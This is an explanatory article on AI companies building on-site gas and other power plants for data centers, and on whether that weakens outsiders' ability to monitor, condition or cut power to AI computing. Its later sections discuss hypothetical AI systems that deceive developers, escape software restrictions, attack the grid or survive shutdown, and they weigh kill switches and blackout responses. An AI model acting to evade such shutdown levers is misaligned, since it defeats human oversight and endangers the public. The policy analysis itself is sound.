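# On-site power for AI data centers and human control over AI

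## What on-site power is and why AI companies build it

An on-site power plant stands at or beside the place that uses its electricity and supplies it directly instead of through the public grid. Factories, refineries and hospitals have long run such plants. Since 2024, AI companies have been building them for data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computer chips where they train and run their models. Most of the new plants burn natural gas in turbines or piston engines. A smaller number use fuel cells or solar panels with batteries, and nuclear projects are further off. The practice is mostly American. About 90 percent of the fossil-fuel capacity that developers have proposed at data centers in the United States, Britain and continental Europe would be in the United States, according to figures from the energy consultancy BloombergNEF cited in Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*,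 a Czech news report.

A data center on the public grid ordinarily depends on a utility, a grid operator and their regulators for its power. A data center with its own power plant may depend on them much less, which raises the question of whether people outside the company could still slow down its AI computing, attach conditions to it or stop it. That depends first on what connection to the grid remains, which the industry's terms do not reliably indicate.

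### The meter and the four kinds of connection

A utility's meter measures electricity at the point where the customer's wires meet the public grid. The power lines, substations and power stations on the grid's side are "in front of the meter". Everything on the customer's side, including generators and batteries, is "behind the meter". The phrase describes only where a generator sits, not whether power can also flow through the meter.

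In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) sort data centers by what their grid connection allows. A campus that draws 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt (GW), uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

If the campus is grid-supplied, all 1,000 MW comes over the utility's wires, and any generators on site are there for outages.

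A grid-parallel campus can draw on its own plant and the grid at the same time, in proportions that vary widely. A campus that needs 1,000 MW at full load is still mainly a grid customer if it has 250 MW of generators and the right to import 1,000 MW, because it imports 750 MW at full load. With 1,200 MW of generators and the same import limit, it can meet its normal demand from its own plant, and the grid can supply the whole load if the plant fails. If it has 1,200 MW of generators but can import only 250 MW, its plant must supply at least 750 MW at full load. If the plant fails then, the operator must find 750 MW elsewhere or switch off the computers that use it.

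An export-only campus runs on its own plant and may send surplus power to the grid, say 200 MW of the plant's 1,200 MW, but it has no right to import power for its computers. It is still electrically part of the grid, because its generators turn in step with the others on the network and it shares the network's frequency and the steadying effect of all the spinning machinery. Only an off-grid campus, which has no operating connection, is electrically separate from the grid.

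A Texas case shows how much authority a grid operator can have over a site behind the meter. In May 2026 the state's utility commission approved an arrangement in Freestone County that nets a 760 MW data center's consumption against the output of a 1,099 MW gas plant. The plant is large enough that the data center could in principle take nothing from the grid. But according to Holbrook and colleagues, ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, can instruct the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. The data center must then cut its consumption or switch to backup generators, which may keep the computers running. The Texas law on such arrangements applies to plants that were already serving the grid by September 2025, so it does not cover a new plant built for a data center.

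"Islanded" is also confusing because it describes a site's current state rather than its type. A grid-connected campus is islanded when it disconnects from the grid and runs on its own generation, and it can reconnect an hour later. "Microgrid" covers both sites that can disconnect from the grid and sites that never had a connection.

News reports often use "off-grid" and "behind the meter" interchangeably. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) uses "off-grid" in its headline, but the article describes the plants as behind the meter, some of them only until a grid connection arrives. The two categories differ greatly in scale. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) gives two counts from July 2026. The data firm Cleanview had found 59 data centers, totaling about 90 GW, with plans for behind-the-meter power,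 while the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 projects, totaling about 10.6 GW, in which on-site power is the primary supply. The two firms surely count by different rules, so the ratio is rough. A campus whose on-site plant is its primary supply may also still have a grid connection.

### What a year's wait costs

Grid electricity is generally cheaper than on-site power, but an AI company may wait years for a connection. A utility has to study how each large new customer would affect the network, and new transmission lines or larger transformers may be needed before the customer can connect. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* puts the wait at up to seven years, and Newsroom America reports waits of up to a decade. Developers lengthen the queue by filing speculative requests with several utilities at once. In mid-2024, the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, 68 percent of them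 from developers who did not control any land, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

The cost of a delay depends on how much a gigawatt of working chips can earn, and published estimates differ by about a factor of ten. Pandey and colleagues put the revenue of an AI cloud, a business that rents out computing, at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that a gigawatt "can yield" $100 billion a year when a company uses it to run its own models and sells the output. These are different businesses, and the larger figure looks like a best case, for a company that can sell nearly everything its chips produce at today's prices. The estimated cost of a power plant for an islanded data center is about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity (the power available to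 the computers, excluding cooling and losses). That equals less than three weeks of revenue at $100 billion a year, or five to six months at $10–12 billion.

SemiAnalysis and Cleanview sell data to this industry and benefit from brisk construction, so an outside check is useful. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, values computing at the market rent of a common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, which is $2.40 an hour. A facility with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 MW, including cooling, so the rent comes to roughly $16 billion per gigawatt per year, or about $1.83 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The paper estimates that a small on-site gas plant produces power at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a data center in Houston would pay 5.5 cents for grid power. Paying five times the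 grid price would therefore take perhaps an eighth of the rent, while waiting three years for grid power would mean losing all of the rent for those years.

In *Election Aftershocks*, a note from the energy-data firm Enverus, Nieboer (2026) estimates that a year with the chips delivered but the site still without power costs $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $8.4–14.7 billion per gigawatt. Enverus also sells data, but three estimates made by different methods fall between about $8 billion and $16 billion, and the economic case for speed doesn't depend on the $100 billion figure.

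It does require the chips to be on hand, or at least on order. Nieboer puts the cost of the same delay at under $1 million per megawatt if it happens before construction begins. A developer who could buy chips on the utility's schedule would lose far less by waiting, though it would also fall behind competitors who didn't wait. Nieboer adds a second motive, unrelated to speed. Enverus compared ten utility tariffs for large customers, and under eight of them customers pay for 70 to 90 percent of their contracted demand over 10 to 20 years, whether or not they use it. A developer facing that bill may well prefer to spend the money on its own plant.

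An on-site plant doesn't have to burn gas. When Newkirk and colleagues include the value of lost computing, solar panels with batteries are the cheapest of the options they compared in 85 percent of locations in the continental United States. This is mainly because they assume that a solar site takes two years to build and a gas plant takes about four years to get. If gas takes three years, the share falls to about 55 percent. But their comparison includes only gas plants with newly ordered turbines, and AI companies have found faster ways to get gas power.

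### The machines

A developer who orders a conventional large gas plant waits about as long as for a grid connection. The National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* puts the US wait for a new large turbine at roughly six years. So data center developers have turned to machines that utilities buy less often.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. An industrial turbine works the same way but is designed for stationary use, runs at lower temperatures and costs less to service. A combined-cycle plant gets 50 to 80 percent more electricity from the same fuel by using the turbine's exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Reciprocating engines are piston engines, like a car's but up to 14 meters long. Fuel cells combine oxygen with hydrogen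 from natural gas in an electrochemical reaction, without combustion, so they cause little air pollution apart from carbon dioxide.

Most of the figures below come from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025. Waits for turbines have lengthened since.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait | Cold start to full output | Cost per kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW, some up to 115 MW | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 |
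| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | about 20 minutes | $1,500–1,800 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | about 400 MW per gas turbine | about 6 years for the turbine, then 2 to build | 30 minutes or more | — |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | about 10 minutes | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | weeks to install after delivery | not advertised | $3,000–4,000 |

At these prices, generators don't account for the full $5 billion per gigawatt. One large Texas campus will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, because cooling takes power and some engines must be kept in reserve. At that ratio, the engines for one gigawatt of computing would cost around $3 billion. The rest presumably goes to batteries, switchgear and price increases since 2025.

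Buyers seem to care most about how long they must wait for delivery. Pandey and colleagues observe that whichever maker can still take orders tends to win the contract, almost regardless of the machine's other merits. A plant that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio supports this. Its 30 machines are a mix of turbines and engines in four models, which makes them awkward to maintain and probably reflects what Williams could get. By September 2026 the earliest delivery slots for turbines were past 2030, and Holbrook and colleagues saw orders moving sharply towards engines.

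### From Memphis to the rest of the industry

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket company SpaceX, was the first to do this on a large scale. In June 2024 it announced that it would build the world's largest AI supercomputer in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that summer that the site, now known as Colossus 1, was drawing only 7 MW from the grid, enough for about 4,000 of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. A 150 MW substation was not due until the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reported that Patel then found 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each in satellite images of the site. They came from VoltaGrid, which supplies power from truck-mounted gas engines.

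VoltaGrid's fleet at the site grew to 34 units, and xAI rented 16 MW industrial turbines from another firm, Solaris, which let it avoid the factory's waiting list. According to Pandey and colleagues, xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months. In January 2025 the utility was still arranging construction of the substation for the first 150 MW, at xAI's expense, and reviewing a request for 150 MW more. "It is a physics problem, not a political problem," the utility's chief executive told Fortune (2025). By then, residents were complaining about more than 35 turbines, which xAI ran without air permits under a disputed exemption for temporary equipment.

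Grid power arrived on May 1, 2025. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the new substation delivered 150 MW, and xAI had added 150 MW of batteries to keep running during outages. Some turbines would be removed, but about half would stay to power the second phase of the project until a second substation was ready, and then serve as backup.

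xAI did not wait for the grid at its second site either. The computers of Colossus 2 are in Memphis and the main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Scientific American gives the familiar reason, that the grid could not supply enough electricity on the company's timeline. By the middle of 2026 there were nearly 60 turbines at the two sites, with 1.5 GW of capacity, by the count in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

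The rest of the industry treated this as a curiosity for about a year, until a series of large orders in late 2025. In October, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the cloud company Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the largest such order until then. xAI ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. Wärtsilä, which makes engines for cruise ships, had 800 MW of American data center contracts. The data center developer Crusoe placed a $1.25 billion order for turbines with Boom Supersonic, which is trying to build a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power generator.

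In 2026 nearly all the large AI companies turned to on-site power. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft contracted for over 5 GW of behind-the-meter power in roughly the first eight months of the year. More than half of that will come from a single plant in Texas, under a 20-year agreement to buy power from the oil company Chevron. Google, which they call historically the most reluctant, is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at a campus in Armstrong County. Meta has signed for several hundred megawatts of small engines. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* reported in August that Amazon had confirmed that a 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas is meant for its data centers.

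In September, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took over orders for up to 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators. The cost is $3.4 billion including engineering and construction, or $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range in the table. Anthropic has also leased a campus south of Dallas. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* quotes a filing in which the campus's developer told regulators that the power plant there will not be "physically interconnected with any utility". The Shackelford County campus got its full permit, for 620 engines, in November.

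As of October 2026, developers had announced more than 115 GW of gas plants at American data centers, but only 4.9 GW was running. In August, most of the operating capacity still belonged to xAI. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of the remaining announced capacity will never be built.

### Bridge power, and why it may stay

At Colossus 1, xAI used what the industry calls bridge power, in which a company runs a site on its own generators until the utility connects it to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues call this the most popular approach, because a large electricity system is cheaper and more reliable than a single plant can be. Bridge power suits AI training especially well. Large GPU clusters break down often enough anyway that a training run can tolerate some interruptions, so the operator needs fewer spare generators before the grid connection is ready.

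In Virginia, the developer Vantage has been running a data center on eight turbines since September 2025. The local utility had told the company that a grid connection would take many years. Vantage plans to connect eventually, but for now the turbines supply all of the site's electricity.

Plants like this may well stay after the grid connection arrives. A data center needs backup generators anyway, and turbines or engines that start within ten minutes can serve as backup, which saves the operator from buying diesel generators. The plant is also paid for by then, so each further hour costs only fuel and upkeep. Mark Daly of BloombergNEF expects that developers who call their gas plants temporary may keep running them for economic reasons, and his colleague Musfika Mishi warns of "fossil fuel lock-in". Campus growth can also keep turbines in place. In Memphis, half the turbines stayed because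 the second phase needed power before the second substation was ready. At a new campus near Brownsville, Texas, SpaceX has permission for 35 temporary mobile turbines, which eight permanent ones will replace.

Some vendors, such as VoltaGrid, sell power as a service under long contracts, and according to Pandey and colleagues, many in the business tell customers to skip the grid entirely. But Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect 99 or 99.9 percent availability while running off-grid and plan to connect to the grid later to cut the remaining downtime by a factor of ten. So a campus may end up with both an on-site plant and a grid connection, whether it first used the plant as a bridge to the grid or started off-grid.

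How much a campus like that could do while disconnected from the grid depends on how much of its power plant the owner kept. According to the equipment lists in Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*, xAI had 12 turbines of about 16 MW each at Colossus 1 later in 2025. Together they could supply about 190 MW, slightly less than two thirds of the 300 MW xAI had requested from the utility.

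## The view that private power weakens human control over AI

AI models can be copied and chips can be smuggled, but a data center campus that uses hundreds of megawatts stays in one place. If it buys power from a utility, people outside the company have some say over it. People who worry about private power think this outside say is worth keeping, and that AI companies are now avoiding it by generating their own power.

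1. The most capable AI systems need large, fixed and visible supplies of electricity, both for training and for use on a large scale.
2. When that electricity comes from a public grid, outsiders have four holds on the site. They know about it, they can attach conditions to its connection, they can monitor how much power it uses, and they can disconnect it.
3. A private power plant removes or weakens each of these holds.
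4. Other means of control, such as restrictions on chips, company safety policies and software that monitors AI systems, may fail, and they don't get stronger when the grid's holds are lost.
5. So people have less control over AI that runs on private power than over the same AI on the grid.

The argument requires only that control through the grid work in some cases where other controls fail. An AI system that deceived its developers and escaped its software restrictions would not gain control of the utility's substation by doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data center in an emergency. A utility's ability to cut the power is one such way.

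### Size and visibility

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 MW and is far too large to pass for an ordinary building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis, but a one-gigawatt campus is a hundred times larger than that limit.

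The premise becomes less secure over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, computing that takes 130 MW today would take about 12 MW in five years, close to the limit. Companies keep building bigger AI systems, so the largest may still need huge campuses then, but a system that is dangerous at today's scale might not need one.

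### What outsiders lose without the grid

A utility learns a good deal about a large customer before connecting it. Texas's Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires a developer to disclose whether it controls the land, whether it has backup generation for at least half its demand, and whether it is considering a similar project elsewhere in the state, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, contains a longer list of questions. NERC wants grid planners to ask whether a data center is for AI training, inference (running a trained model) or cryptocurrency mining. It also wants them to review a mining site again if the owner later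 converts it to AI training.

These recommendations are not binding, and they concern only computing sites that interact with the main grid. However, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) includes a proposal to register large computing sites and make them subject to its reliability standards. The draft criteria cover sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts, so a campus with no grid connection would presumably fall outside them.

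Outsiders would still know that an off-grid campus exists. Satellites can observe it without a utility's cooperation, and a large gas plant makes a site more conspicuous, as xAI's generators in Memphis did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite, aerial and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. A government might still be able to hide a site. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, which suggests that substantial covert generation is possible. For an ordinary commercial campus, though, outsiders would mainly lose information about what the computers are doing, which satellites cannot provide.

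Conditions on grid connection are harder to replace. In Texas, developers must pay $100,000 towards a study of their project's effect on the grid and make financial commitments. Sites that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that allows remote disconnection, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6*. These terms protect the grid and its other customers and don't address AI safety. But a government could add terms that do, such as requiring a data center to demonstrate a working emergency shutdown before it gets power. There is some precedent for setting different terms for one kind of computing. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners that lets it make them cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

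A developer who doesn't need a grid connection can ignore all such terms. The Lowdown Blog's *Facing More Local Data Center Resistance, AI Cos Build Off-Grid Power Plants* (2026) reports that a handful of states have made it easier to build without one by loosening their rules on who may build power plants and where. "They removed local control completely," said Amy Margolies, who opposes an off-grid data center near Davis, West Virginia, that benefited from a 2025 state law.

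Strict conditions on grid connections may drive developers off the grid. In Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*, lawyers predict that Senate Bill 6 will make data center operators rely more on power from outside the traditional grid. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use control of electricity to enforce AI safety, because a private plant becomes more attractive as a government demands more in exchange for a connection. A company that objected to AI safety rules would have the most reason to build one.

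Even on the grid, monitoring electricity use gives only limited control over AI. A utility can see that a customer has a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines look much the same. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the size of a load doesn't show whether a site runs AI. Metering is more useful once officials know that a site runs AI, because it would show whether the site had doubled its consumption or kept running after its owner agreed to stop. It could also help countries check each other's compliance with a treaty. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier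 to share.

Grid operators have their own reasons to want more detailed data. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that large computing loads have dropped or oscillated within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. NERC has asked transmission owners to install recorders to capture these events. An off-grid campus has no utility meter, so unless a law requires otherwise, outsiders get only the company's own readings, if any.

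Disconnection is the form of control people usually have in mind when they talk about pulling the plug. Senate Bill 6 lets the grid operator ERCOT disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, as Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports. Some in the industry call it the "Kill Switch Bill". That name is exaggerated, because ERCOT can use this authority when electricity is short, not when an AI system is dangerous. As a milder option, ERCOT can have utilities require large customers either to start their backup generators or to cut their load, according to COMPASS (2025), a policy summary from the University of Texas. The generators may keep the computers running, as at the Freestone County site.

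So disconnecting a data center from the grid stops its computing only if its backup generation is too small or runs out of fuel. A private plant that can power the whole campus removes the first limit and, as long as fuel keeps arriving, the second. If a grid-connected campus can separate from the grid and keep running at full load, it is as hard to stop by disconnection as one that was never connected.

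Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for enforcing an AI treaty, because the operator of a data center can cut power to all its chips from a single point. A privately powered campus can have such a point too, but the people who control it work for the company. Outsiders would have to persuade or compel them to cut the power, whereas a utility could disconnect a grid-dependent campus without the company's help.

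### The argument from asymmetry

A more alarming version of the view is that a grid failure could harm people but leave the AI running. Suppose a city's hospitals and water pumps share a grid with a large AI campus, and the grid fails for two weeks. A campus that depends on the grid stops once its backup fuel runs out, but one with its own power plant and fuel supply may keep running while the hospitals and pumps run short of power.

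Private power could matter if an AI system, or a group of people using one, wanted to weaken a society that might resist it. While the AI depends on the grid, attacking the grid would endanger its own power supply. Private power would remove that deterrent. It would also undermine a deliberate blackout as a defense, because a government that cut off a whole region to stop a rogue AI would inflict the full harm on the public and might not stop the AI.

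For the attack scenario to happen, the AI would have to be both hostile and able to bring down a grid. Its campus would also have to keep working while the surrounding region did not, with staff whose own homes had no power. The defensive blackout argument requires only that the campus can outlast the blackout, but its importance depends on whether a government would ever try one.

### Why a grid shutdown is a last resort

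*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how governments might respond to a loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The first task is containment, which means depriving the AI of the infrastructure it needs to survive and operate. The paper lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. Power is last because shutting it down would do the most harm.

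He then sorts the possible responses into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure more seriously, for instance by shutting down cloud regions, disrupting networks or disabling robots. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including the power grid.

Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its own future, because the shutdown itself would almost certainly be a catastrophe. It could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would require authorization at the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat was real. His rule of thumb is that governments should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Private power makes a grid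 shutdown harder to justify by this rule, because each campus with its own plant lowers the chance that a blackout would stop the AI without reducing the harm to the public.

Losing the option of shutting down the grid may not matter much, because the option is so terrible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down AI that is confined to data centers. They mention shutting down parts of the grid only as a response to AI that has spread to other computers, such as people's own, and are unsure it would work.

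The more serious loss is the ability to cut off one campus and leave the rest of the grid running. Gruetzemacher's scheme classes this as a Class 0 measure. It would harm far fewer people, although some data centers also host services that hospitals or banks rely on. He thinks an incident too large for one data center would probably involve many more than two or three. Officials might then have to deal with dozens of private plants, each with its own staff and controls, whereas a grid operator could have disconnected grid-dependent campuses remotely.

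Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation have a physical shutdown that humans control and no cyberattack can bypass, and that restarting require two people. This safeguard would also apply to private plants. It would help against an AI system that had taken over a plant's software, but it would give outsiders leverage over the company only if some of them could use the shutdown themselves.

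### The facts that would decide it

The case depends first on whether campuses can do without the grid, and industry executives disagree about how many will try. Latitude Media's *Developers say off-grid data centers won't be a huge part* reports that developers at the company's conference agreed that off-grid projects would supply only a small fraction of new AI capacity. Brock Andrus, whose company Joule is building an off-grid campus in Utah, said that customers still want a grid connection as a "safety net", even if it comes five or more years later. Yuval Bachar, who runs the data center company ECL, expects many sites with their own power never to go back to the grid, according to Data Center Frontier's *Powering AI When the Grid Can't*. But counting off-grid sites would miss part of the problem, since a campus that keeps a grid connection as a backup may be able to run for months without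 it. It matters more how much computing such campuses could sustain while disconnected from the grid, and for how long.

That depends on whether a private plant can keep running without outside help. It needs fuel, spare parts and operators, and the campus needs more than electricity. Axios' *Future of Energy* reports that one off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours. Private plants can also depend on government approval. The same newsletter reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5 GW campus for Oracle, which could contribute to a delay of years. If officials who control land, fuel or permits can also quickly stop a plant that is already running, then private power changes who has leverage over AI more than it reduces total leverage.

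The comparison also holds only if control through the grid would have worked. Someone would need the legal authority to disconnect a data center because its AI was dangerous, and would have to be willing to act early enough that backup fuel didn't matter. Texas wrote its disconnection authority for electricity shortages. The asymmetry argument also depends on a campus being able to keep running through a long regional blackout, and on enough of the world's AI computing being on such campuses that a blackout elsewhere would have little effect on the total.

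## Three reasons for thinking that it does not

Someone might doubt that private power weakens human control over AI for any of three reasons. A campus with its own power plant may depend on outsiders as much as before, only on different ones. Its independence may make the public safer. Or electricity may never have been a good way to control AI, so losing that control matters little. These arguments don't combine very well. For instance, if officials can easily stop a campus by closing a gas valve, saboteurs may be able to as well.

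### Dependence moves

This argument is reconstructed mostly from observations that researchers on AI treaties made for other purposes. A continental grid is hard to interrupt because thousands of power stations feed it, and when one fails, the others usually make up the difference before customers notice. An off-grid campus instead depends on one plant, one crew of operators, and perhaps one pipeline, so anything that cuts off its gas also shuts down its computers.

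If the gas supply to an off-grid campus stops, its spare gas generators don't help, because they burn gas from the same pipe. A campus on the grid can fall back on diesel generators, but an off-grid campus has no backup unless it also bought diesel generators or stores a second fuel. So an official with authority over the gas valve might shut down an off-grid campus sooner than a utility could shut down one on the grid. The off-grid campus also depends on a small number of manufacturers for parts and on regulators for permits, all of them outside the company.

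A data center with its own power also needs workers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it technically feasible, under demanding conditions, for a country to cheat on an AI treaty by hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. The main obstacle seems to be the hands-on maintenance that large training runs currently require, so even a government with every reason to keep people away from its chips would struggle to do without technicians. According to the paper, underground sites with off-grid power would probably be much easier to maintain. Private power therefore doesn't keep technicians out, and the site would still depend on workers who could refuse to come in.

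The best reply is that dependence gives outsiders leverage only if some of them can use it deliberately and in time. The Virginia data center that lost its turbines for 24 hours was fragile, but nobody had decided to stop it. A manufacturer that withheld spare parts might wait months for a turbine to fail. A pipeline company could act faster, but it has a contract to deliver gas and no obvious authority to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. The campus's owner can also see these weak points and pay to remove some of them.

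The argument is also much stronger for a campus with no grid connection than for one with both a grid connection and its own gas plant. If either supply can carry the whole load, outsiders would have to cut off both to shut the campus down, so the private plant makes it harder to stop. This may be the usual case, since many developers eventually want a grid connection.

Data centers could also come to depend less on workers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that can "survive and function without human maintainers". No data center runs that way today, but counting on technicians as a safeguard assumes that the emergency will come before robots can do their jobs.

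### Independence protects people

On this view, private power makes a campus less dependent on outsiders, which is a reason to want it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), written with graduate researchers at Columbia University, makes part of this argument, treating "continuity of compute" as a matter of national security. It counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI in which the system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. Over half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without waiting for a human operator. If a blackout stops the data centers behind these systems, the services that rely on them may stop too.

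The American Security Project therefore wants much more redundancy. A fully fault-tolerant data center has two of everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware. Standby sites for the worst threats would be elsewhere in the region or hundreds of miles away. The organization estimates that this and related work would cost at least $500 billion by 2030 beyond what companies already plan to spend, and it asks for faster permits for power projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue for a more resilient AI ecosystem. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the technology develops, and they propose neither winning a race to advanced AI nor restricting progress towards it.

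These are arguments for resilience in general, and an on-site power plant is one obvious way to get it. On-site power might even help in an AI emergency. Vermeer discusses "hunter/killer" AI, software that would seek out copies of a rogue system and remove them. This software would have access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use machines it had broken into. People defending themselves this way would want their data centers to have power during a blackout.

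The parts of the argument about households and about isolating one campus are also reconstructed. A 1,000 MW campus on the grid competes with homes for electricity in a shortage, and the utility may spread some of the cost of new lines and power stations across all its customers. An off-grid campus avoids both problems, although it still competes for gas.

An off-grid AI also can't use its own demand to disturb the public grid. The American Security Project warns that attackers who controlled a data center's workload could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW, possibly setting off failures across the network. An AI system that controlled its campus could presumably do the same. Even normal training causes swings. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, when power use across the data center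 changed by tens of megawatts in an instant. At an off-grid campus, a swing like that would strain only the campus's own power plant. This complicates the asymmetry argument, because an AI on the grid has a reason not to attack it but also has a means of attack that an off-grid AI lacks.

Isolation also helps in a shutdown. Scher and Thiergart note that unplugging a data center harms other people if important non-AI computing shares the building, so they advise keeping the two apart. Likewise, if a power plant serves only one AI campus, officials can shut it down without taking electricity from anyone else.

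This last benefit is probably small, because a utility can already disconnect a single large customer without cutting power to the city around it. A separate plant would matter only if officials were otherwise going to black out a whole region. It would then matter a great deal, but officials would also need someone to turn the plant off.

A more serious difficulty is that equipment built to keep computers running through an attack will also keep them running through an unwelcome government order to shut down. A standby site hundreds of miles away takes over whether the first site lost power because of a storm, sabotage or a court order. Barnett and Scher ask whether countries should agree early not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines, because hidden or hardened projects could make it impossible to build an "Off Switch", their name for an internationally coordinated ability to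 halt dangerous AI.

The American Security Project, which advocates resilience, wants Washington to designate data centers as the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector and set federal standards for their security. Officials with that authority could perhaps also require a reliable shutdown, which would partly answer the concern. But private power doesn't put those standards in place, and it may not protect data centers much from attack either. According to the group's report, hackers linked to the Chinese government have already compromised thirteen American gas pipeline operators.

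### Electricity is the wrong thing to control

This position has the most support in print, though its supporters were mostly writing about treaties, not about who owns the power plant. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including untracked chips, training spread across many small sites, more efficient algorithms, the release of a dangerous model and the political influence of AI companies. None of the fifteen concerns electricity supply. Barnett mentions powering chips down only as a last resort for countries that don't trust each other's monitoring, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware is off.

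Other treaty proposals have a similar emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight of them into 34 categories. The proposals treat electricity mainly as something to measure, and five of the eight would monitor consumption to find hidden sites. Four include kill switches, but these control the chips. This is only weak evidence that private power is harmless, because a government that has signed a treaty can presumably order its own companies to switch off. The proposals' writers therefore had little reason to worry about who owned the generators.

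Scher and Thiergart discuss unplugging more directly, as one measure among dozens. In their version, the operator disconnects the data center from both its primary and backup power supply, then shows other countries that it has done so. Inspectors might not need to enter, because they could check the site's power draw or look for heat with thermal cameras. But they would have to know about any on-site generation, since a campus with its own plant could keep running without the grid. Alternatively, the operator could unplug only the AI chips. Cameras could confirm this, and so could a visitor who found the chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in their racks.

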